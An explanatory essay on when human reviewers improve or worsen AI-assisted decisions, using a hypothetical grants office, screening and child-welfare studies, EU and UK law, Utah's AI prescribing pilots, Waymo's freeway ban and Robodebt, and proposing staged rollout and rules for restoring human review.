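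Meehl did not defend expert intuition in general. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies comparing experts' judgement with statistical prediction, of which no more than 5% favoured the experts. People can persuade themselves that almost anything is a broken leg that justifies overriding the prediction. A caseworker's feeling that a claimant sounded evasive on the telephone does not settle a claim in the way that a letter showing she lost her job last week might.

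In the grants office's audit of overrides, caseworkers were right three times out of four when they had contextual information, but less than a third of the time when they did not. If they overrode the AI on 12 of the confident claims where they had such information, and were right at the same rate, they would correct nine errors and introduce three. The number of correct decisions would rise from 890 to 896, whereas the unrestricted second look lowered it to 870.

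Whoever opens the letter or takes the call can move the claim out of the automatic queue, so nobody has to read all 600 files on which the AI is confident. If the same kind of fact keeps coming up, the office should add a question to the form so that the AI can use the answer.

A change that affects many claims at once calls for a broader exception. If the eligibility rules changed last week, or a flood has destroyed one town's payroll records, the AI's confidence labels are based on claims unlike the new ones. The office should send all the affected claims to people until it has audited enough of them to know how well the AI performs on them. Caseworkers may also find these claims hard, but they can ask for more evidence.

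### When the AI's data are wrong

An AI can also be confidently wrong because its input data is bad. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a case of this at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, a computer model gave the hotline's staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible neglect or abuse. Staff decided which reports to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases.

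The county later discovered that a fault had given the model wrong values, often zeros where there should have been a record. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far too high or too low. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what they had done.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The county opened a case for the family after more than half of the investigations in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Staff were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the system marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

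Staff didn't need to know about the fault to compensate for it. They had heard the call, they could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to do the job before the scores existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions explain the result, but they couldn't test that, and they question whether staff hired later would do as well. They also judged decisions mainly against the corrected score, which may be wrong about a family. The study is good evidence that people can limit the damage from a faulty system, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions when the system works.

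Suppose the grants office's link to the tax database fails and returns an income of zero for everyone. The AI will confidently recommend paying, so under selective automation the money will go out without anyone seeing the claims. A caseworker who reads only the AI's summary will see the same zero and approve the claim, so caseworkers add protection only if they can also see the original records. It is cheaper for the office to have software halt automatic payments when the share of zero incomes jumps, and to compare a few of the AI's inputs with the original records each day.

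### Letting the AI decide how many people look

An AI can also help decide how much human attention a case gets. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

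*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly assigned to one of the two procedures. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
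|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The trial's main purpose was to check that this didn't lead to more missed cancers, so the researchers counted *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. They had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The procedure met that standard, as the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher.

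Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have made the women ill, and the results don't show whether fewer women will die.

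The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It didn't test leaving radiologists out either, since at least one read every mammogram. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, provides some evidence on that. AI alone found about 98% as many cancers there as two radiologists did, with a range from 93% to 104%.

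A rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" may need adjusting when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

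The grants office could copy the Swedish procedure by having two caseworkers decide each uncertain claim separately and a third settle any disagreement. This would take about 186 hours. If the caseworkers' errors were independent, they would get about 358 of the 400 claims right, bringing the office's total to 928. But colleagues with the same training probably share many of their errors, so the true gain would be smaller. Telephoning employers about the disputed claims would give about the same total in 105 hours.

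## Reasons other than accuracy for keeping a person, and what the law requires

On the 600 claims where the grants office's AI is confident, it is right 95% of the time, while caseworkers who see its advice are right 90% of the time. The office may still have good reasons to involve people, but most of these are reasons to have them hear appeals, audit decisions or set the rules, and don't require a person to decide all 600 claims.

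### What a person can add besides accuracy

A claimant who loses their rent money may want somebody to answer for it. The caseworker signed the letter, but the head of the office chose the AI, set its threshold and decided that 12 minutes was long enough to read a file. The claimant needs a named official who can explain the decision, correct it and face consequences if the system is bad. That official need not have decided the claim, unless a statute gives the decision to a particular officer. HSF Kramer (2025), a law firm, reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers it unresolved whether public bodies may lawfully automate particular statutory functions.

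People also have an interest in being heard. Appeals serve that interest only for those who use them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that a right to ask for human review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it. If the AI wrongly refuses 60 claimants and one in ten appeals, at least 54 will stay wrongly refused. The office could instead telephone everyone it proposes to refuse before the refusal takes effect. Claimants it is about to pay don't need a hearing. With 300 proposed refusals and ten minutes a call, the calls would take 50 hours, a quarter of the time needed to read every file.

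Some decisions involve a choice between values. If the office can make that choice in advance, a rule is enough, as when the head of the office decided that a wrong refusal does as much harm as four wrong payments. But no rule written in advance will settle every hardship-fund case, such as that of a farmer who has savings but needs them to replace a dead herd. Green recommends basing an algorithm's role on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, is open to inspection and meets a standard that is stricter when the stakes are higher.

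| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps |

A score can also distort the value judgement the person is there to make. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. An office that keeps a caseworker to weigh a farmer's circumstances may therefore do better to hide the AI's recommendation from the caseworker.

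Another reason to keep people is that an AI can repeat one error across every similar case. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims come from seasonal workers. If one caseworker in ten misreads the rule for these workers, the office will get about five of their claims wrong, but if the AI misreads it, all 50 will be wrong. Having caseworkers review the AI's decisions would correct only some of these errors. If they behaved as they did in the two-step test, they would reach the right answer themselves on 40 of the claims but keep it on only 28, leaving 22 wrong.

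An audit suits this problem better. A random check of 60 decisions has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 50 errors, compared with 27% if there are only five. The auditors would then have to recognise a pattern, perhaps by running more seasonal workers' claims through the AI, but once they had found the cause, the office could reopen all 50. An audit comes too late for people who have already suffered irreversible harm, so the case for checking each decision in advance is stronger for deportations and operations, if the checkers can catch the error.

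Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system. A supervisor can do this without deciding any claims, provided the office can still do the work once the AI is off. If the office has cut caseworkers' time from 200 hours to the 80 they need for the claims on which the AI is unsure, they could decide only 400 of the next 1,000 claims without the AI. A manager would then be very reluctant to switch it off.

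### Whether human oversight gives false comfort

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required officials to keep the discretion to override it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection, because people can't provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes.

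Green gives the example of a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence of a defendant named Loomis because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that can't change any is useless. Green adds that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy or fairness, it should have examined them instead of relying on judges' discretion.

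Green also criticises guidance from European and British regulators that treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This could go wrong in the grants office, where a perfect reviewer of the 600 confident claims would agree with the AI on 570 of them, or 95%. If the office set a target for overrides to prove that caseworkers were involved, the caseworkers would have to overturn correct decisions.

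The reviewer may also take the blame for faults in a system that somebody else designed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, early headlines blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but a valve had also jammed open, the control room gave them misleading information about the water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

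Elish sees the same pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. But investigators' preliminary report found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. There were also concerns that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the fault may not have been entirely the software's.

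A person who ignores an obvious warning should be held responsible, and Elish doesn't claim otherwise. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same information, time and authority would have caught the mistake. The grants office's caseworkers give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 30% of the time, so disciplining the one whose error reaches the newspapers would mostly be punishing someone for bad luck. The office should also ask why managers relied on a check that fails so often.

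### Replies to Green

Green accepts that better training and design would probably improve oversight, and that how far they could improve it is an open question, but doubts that this would be enough to make oversight work. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The policies also call for both consistency and flexibility without explaining how to choose between them.

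Human oversight sometimes works, so Green's pessimism can go too far. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores. Kahn and colleagues later found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, though the study could not show that training was the reason. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment improved on GPT-4o where its confidence was low. People seem to be useful overseers when they have information the AI lacks, or when they are better than the AI at the cases they review. Green's objection still applies to a law that requires a reviewer everywhere, regardless of whether either condition is met.

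Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify an algorithm whose purpose is unjust. They might make matters worse, because a surveillance system that made no mistakes would be harder for critics to oppose. This is a good argument for deciding whether to use a system at all before deciding who should oversee it. The argument is weaker against a system that pays grants, which few people would oppose if it were accurate and fair.

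Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead of human oversight alone. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification, including evidence that any proposed human role works, and get approval through a public review. The public might also approve a bad system, so there should be evidence that public review works, just as there should be for human reviewers. But the grants office could write the justification now, since it has measured how many decisions are right with and without caseworkers.

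### What the law asks people to understand

The main rules differ in what they expect of the person, and none of them sets a pass mark for reviewers.

| Rule | What people must understand | Does it require proof that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Enough about AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms to use it in an informed way, with no guaranteed level for anyone | No |
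| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the tendency to over-rely on it | Oversight must be effective, but there is no set test |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Whatever competence and training the oversight role needs | Users must monitor the system, but need not test the overseers |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A and 22C | Not specified | Human involvement must be meaningful, but there is no set test |
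| Political Declaration on military AI | The system's abilities and limits, well enough to make judgements in context | No |
| Geneva agreement of November 2026 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

The EU weakened Article 4 in July 2026. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but now they have to take measures to support its development, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general course could now satisfy Article 4 even if it did not improve anyone's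 decisions.

Articles 14 and 26 cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and their obligations don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the same amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, that article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, credit scoring and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

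The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text of the EU AI Act, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These areas include some of the situations where a false match could do the most harm.

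The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation using the system. The organisation must give overseers training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

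Article 14 mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry that suppliers will respond with just a notice. Workload and the working environment, which suppliers don't control, also contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 calls for effective oversight, suppliers' measures must make the bias less likely, and that the organisations using the systems share this responsibility.

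Even on that reading, a breach would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind, one bad decision doesn't establish a bias, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert testimony, perhaps based on the times at which reviewers made their decisions. An office that had run a two-step test or a test with seeded errors could offer much better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a law that names only automation bias may encourage suppliers to make reviewers too suspicious.

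### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK took a different approach when new rules on automated decisions replaced Article 22 of its data protection regulation on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

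Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

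Article 22A requires consideration of how far a decision relied on profiling, but doesn't otherwise define meaningful involvement. Ministers may define it further. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London's local authorities, advises that human review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended for law enforcement, also applies the question of meaningful involvement to the reconsideration of a decision, so a police force can't assume that a cursory reconsideration makes up for a lack of meaningful involvement in the original decision.

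Many organisations don't recognise when their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment probably relied on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, and Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) said a statutory code of practice should follow later in the year.

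### Rules for military AI

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use. One aim of the training, according to the provision as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, is to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, and the provision includes no commitment to show that trained personnel make fewer mistakes.

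Kahn and colleagues point out that rejecting a system's correct output can be just as dangerous. Their example is the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

There are no binding rules on autonomous weapons yet, though there may be later. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). In a provisional text from May 2025, the UN's expert group told states to detect, correct or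 reduce automation bias as far as possible. If that wording is kept, states will need a way to measure the bias in order to detect it.

### How a nominal reviewer can change the rules

When legal duties depend on whether a machine decided alone, an organisation can reduce them by adding a person. Suppose the grants office is in the UK and lets its AI decide the 600 high-confidence claims. Those claimants then have the protections of Article 22C, including a right to proper review by a person. A caseworker spending a minute on each claim could click "approve" on all 600 in ten hours. If a court accepted this as meaningful involvement, the office would no longer owe the claimants those protections, although LOTI notes that other duties of review and transparency often still apply.

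Since April 2025, US government policy has required extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has decided that several tools presumed to be high-impact are not, because its staff don't rely entirely on their output.

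One of these tools is a surveillance tower that scans for people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts officers when it detects something that is probably a person. The department says the AI only signals that it has detected something it was trained to recognise. There is a reasonable case for this view, because an alert doesn't establish that anyone has broken the law, and the officers who respond can see who is there before deciding what to do.

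Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, replies that officers can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where the department sends them. An arrest may follow, and even an encounter with armed officers can seriously affect a migrant. Froude also argues that people can't judge an AI's output independently once they have seen it. That argument is too broad, since it would make almost any AI that people consult count as high-impact. Froude's point about the towers is stronger because it doesn't depend on the officers' psychology. If officers would not have gone somewhere without the alert, the alert was a principal basis for sending them, however carefully they behaved once there.

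The disagreement is therefore partly about which decision to examine, the dispatch or the arrest. The EU's Court of Justice looked at the whole process in its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a score, even when an employee has real power to decide otherwise. An organisation could thus meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and still be making decisions that count as automated under EU data protection law.

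An organisation can measure how decisive its AI is by comparing what staff do with and without an alert. In the grants office's fraud example, caseworkers investigated 80 out of 100 flagged claims and 20 out of 100 unflagged ones, although fraud was equally common in both groups. If the claims were otherwise alike, about 60 of the 80 investigations happened only because of the flag, even though a caseworker approved every one.

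## Removing a person in stages, and putting one back

Suppose the grants office concludes that the law and its duties to claimants allow the AI alone to decide the 600 claims where the AI is confident. The AI's accuracy figures still come from a test, and live claims may include kinds of case the test lacked. If the office withdraws its caseworkers in stages, it can look for errors on those cases while people are still there to correct them.

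### Four stages

In the first stage, the AI processes every live claim, but caseworkers decide without seeing its answers, so its mistakes can't hurt anyone. In the second, caseworkers see each recommendation, and nothing takes effect until they approve it. In the third, the AI's decisions take effect at once, and a caseworker reviews every one the next day. In the fourth, caseworkers review only a random sample, and they keep doing so for as long as the office uses the AI.

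Before each stage begins, the office should write down what result would justify moving on.

| Stage | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | In an audit of 300 confident claims, the AI's error rate is clearly below the 10% for caseworkers with advice |
| 2. Approval of every claim | No more than half of the caseworkers' overrides are right |
| 3. Review of every decision afterwards | The error rate is still below 10% after allowing for errors that reviewers miss, and corrections reach claimants before the rent is due |
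| 4. Review of a random sample | None, because the office stays at this stage |

The audit needs about 300 claims because a smaller sample would leave too much doubt about the AI's error rate. If the AI gets 15 of 300 claims wrong, or 5%, its true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If it gets 5 of 100 wrong, which is also 5%, the true rate could be as high as 11%, which is worse than the caseworkers' rate.

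The second stage tests whether the caseworkers' approval improves decisions. If most of their overrides are right, the caseworkers should stay. If they rarely override the AI, seeded errors will show whether the AI is nearly always right or the caseworkers have stopped reading.

The third stage is suitable only for decisions where somebody can undo a mistake. A family can receive its rent money a day late, but reviewing an operation the next day won't help the patient.

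### The Utah acne pilot

Utah is using similar stages for an AI that prescribes acne treatments through an app from the company Nolla Health. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it goes out, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the second stage adds 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires two physicians to approve each early prescription and describes the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions.

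The state promises that pilots will advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and it requires more than a set number of patients before a pilot moves from approval to later review. Physicians must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", a rule that makes it refuse or hand over a case, such as a pregnant patient's. Both conditions must hold "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

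An AI's agreement with physicians doesn't by itself establish that it is safe to work independently. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made this point in a letter about an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI made by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the early results also came from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed, though the state has begun an independent review.

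An agreement rate between clinicians and an AI is easier to interpret when compared with how often physicians agree with each other. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If two physicians who judge the same patients separately also agree 96% of the time, physicians disagree with the AI no more often than with each other. If the two physicians agree 99% of the time, physicians disagree with the AI four times as often as with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish this comparison.

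Utah also improved its conditions for Doctronic. Originally the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. A good record with one kind of medicine is poor evidence of how well Doctronic will handle another, just as the grants office's AI can do well on salaried claims and badly on self-employed ones.

### What a record without errors can show

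Suppose physicians find no mistakes in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 5% standard, the true error rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 3%. For larger numbers of cases, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

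| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 500 clean cases, as many as six prescriptions in 1,000 could still be wrong. That rate may be acceptable for a mild skin cream. But Utah's 95% standard allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and the true rate of disagreement could then be about 11%.

The table's figures also hold only if reviewers notice every error. In the two-step test, the grants office's caseworkers caught only 84 of the AI's 150 errors, or 56%. If physicians caught the same share, finding no errors in 500 prescriptions would be consistent with a true error rate as high as about 1.1% (0.6% divided by 0.56). A second reviewer would raise the share caught to 81% if the two missed errors independently, but would add little if both tended to miss the same ones. The share that reviewers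 catch can be measured by planting known errors among the cases they review.

### Rare and severe harm

If an AI's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients was seriously harmed. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 cases, and people might be hurt during those cases. Some harms also appear weeks after a physician has reviewed the prescription and found nothing wrong.

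It is better to limit the damage the AI can do. Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments. It must refuse or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

The company or the state can then test those rules directly. If testers invent 3,000 patients who mention a pregnancy in different ways, and the AI stops every time, it probably fails in no more than 0.1% of such cases. If 2% of real patients are pregnant, at most about one patient in 50,000 would be pregnant and get past the rule. Testers would have to review 150,000 ordinary prescriptions to show the same thing. The result is reliable only if the invented patients resemble real ones, so the testers should include people who give vague or contradictory answers.

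Deliberate attacks need separate tests. In the Doctronic pilot, outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

### A good average and a failure on the freeway

People also make mistakes, so the AI doesn't need a perfect record to be an improvement. Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company has an interest in the result, but its estimate of the human injury-crash rate would have to be more than five times too high for the cars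 to be no safer.

A system with an average this good can still fail in unusual conditions. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass a police traffic break, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

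If one mile in a million ran past an active freeway closure, 270 million miles would include only 270 such miles, too few to affect the average much. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in a count of injury crashes. The department sensibly acted on near misses rather than waiting for a car to hit a road worker.

The restriction also covered only the conditions in which the cars had failed, and they kept carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo voluntarily extended the freeway pause to its other markets. It planned to continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*.

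The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the cars entered construction zones again. More ordinary miles would therefore be poor evidence that a new fix works. Waymo would need to test the cars at many closures of different kinds, and even 100 tests without a failure would leave a failure rate of up to 3% plausible.

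### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks without first gathering this sort of evidence. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their income. The scheme used a simple calculation, not AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

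Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, so the calculation went wrong for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed.

Staff used to investigate such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. In its 2023 *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

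A silent trial would probably have exposed the fault. Staff had already investigated thousands of cases, so before sending anyone a letter, the department could have compared the debts calculated by averaging with the debts that pay records supported.

The government also had good reason to bring the checks back. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in favour of individual claimants, finding that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, but it kept sending other people letters based on the same calculation until 2019.

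### What should bring people back

The grants office can avoid arguing about whether a problem is serious enough by agreeing on its responses in advance.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its instructions | The old version keeps deciding while the new one runs silently on the same claims |
| The rules change, or a new kind of claim appears | Caseworkers decide the affected claims |
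| A monthly audit of 100 confident claims finds ten or more errors | Caseworkers approve every claim of the types where the errors occurred |
| Appeals or complaints jump | Auditors check an extra 100 decisions that week |
| One error causes severe harm | Automatic decisions stop until somebody has found the cause |

The threshold of ten errors is a compromise. While the AI's error rate stays at 5%, a monthly audit of 100 claims will find ten or more errors by chance about once in three years. If the rate doubles to 10%, the audit has a 55% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month and an 80% chance within two months. A threshold of seven would detect the change sooner but raise far more false alarms.

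A percentage such as Utah's 10% minimum can leave the sample too small. If an app issues 200 prescriptions a month, physicians need to check only 20. Even if 5% of its prescriptions were wrong, there would be a 36% chance that those 20 included no errors. The office should therefore audit a fixed number of claims rather than a fixed percentage.

Utah requires a company to report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, which immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to a physician. This works only if the company learns of the event, so patients and pharmacists also need a way to report directly to the state.

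### Who can restore review

Stopping the AI should be easier than restarting it. At the grants office, any caseworker or auditor should be able to halt automatic decisions on one type of claim for a day. The chief auditor should be able to restore human review for longer without asking the manager whose budget benefits from automation. Restarting should require new evidence and the approval of both the chief auditor and the head of the office. The supplier can advise but shouldn't have a veto.

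The Doctronic pilot shows why people need to settle this early. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for its immediate suspension. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That was a reasonable answer at that stage, but it would be much weaker once renewals go out without approval. The board can only advise, while the state's AI office can modify or cancel the pilot.

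Nolla's contract divides the authority differently. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires every party to agree in writing to any change in the company's safety protocol. Neither the company nor the state can loosen or tighten the protocol alone, but the state can end the agreement at any time.

The authority to restore human review is of little use without staff to do it. Suppose the grants office receives 1,000 claims a month, and fully reviewing the 600 high-confidence ones would take 120 hours. If the office has 40 hours in reserve, it can review only 200 of them, and the backlog will grow by 400 claims a month. But if the problem affects only the 150 high-confidence claims from self-employed people, reviewing those will take 30 hours, which the reserve can cover.

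For a wider failure, the office needs a plan to borrow people, such as former caseworkers in other departments or staff from a neighbouring office. They must have access to the records and know the current rules, and they should regularly decide some claims without AI to keep the skill. The office must also decide which claimants to help first if there is a queue. It can test the plan by switching the AI off for a day each year and counting how many claims are still waiting that evening.
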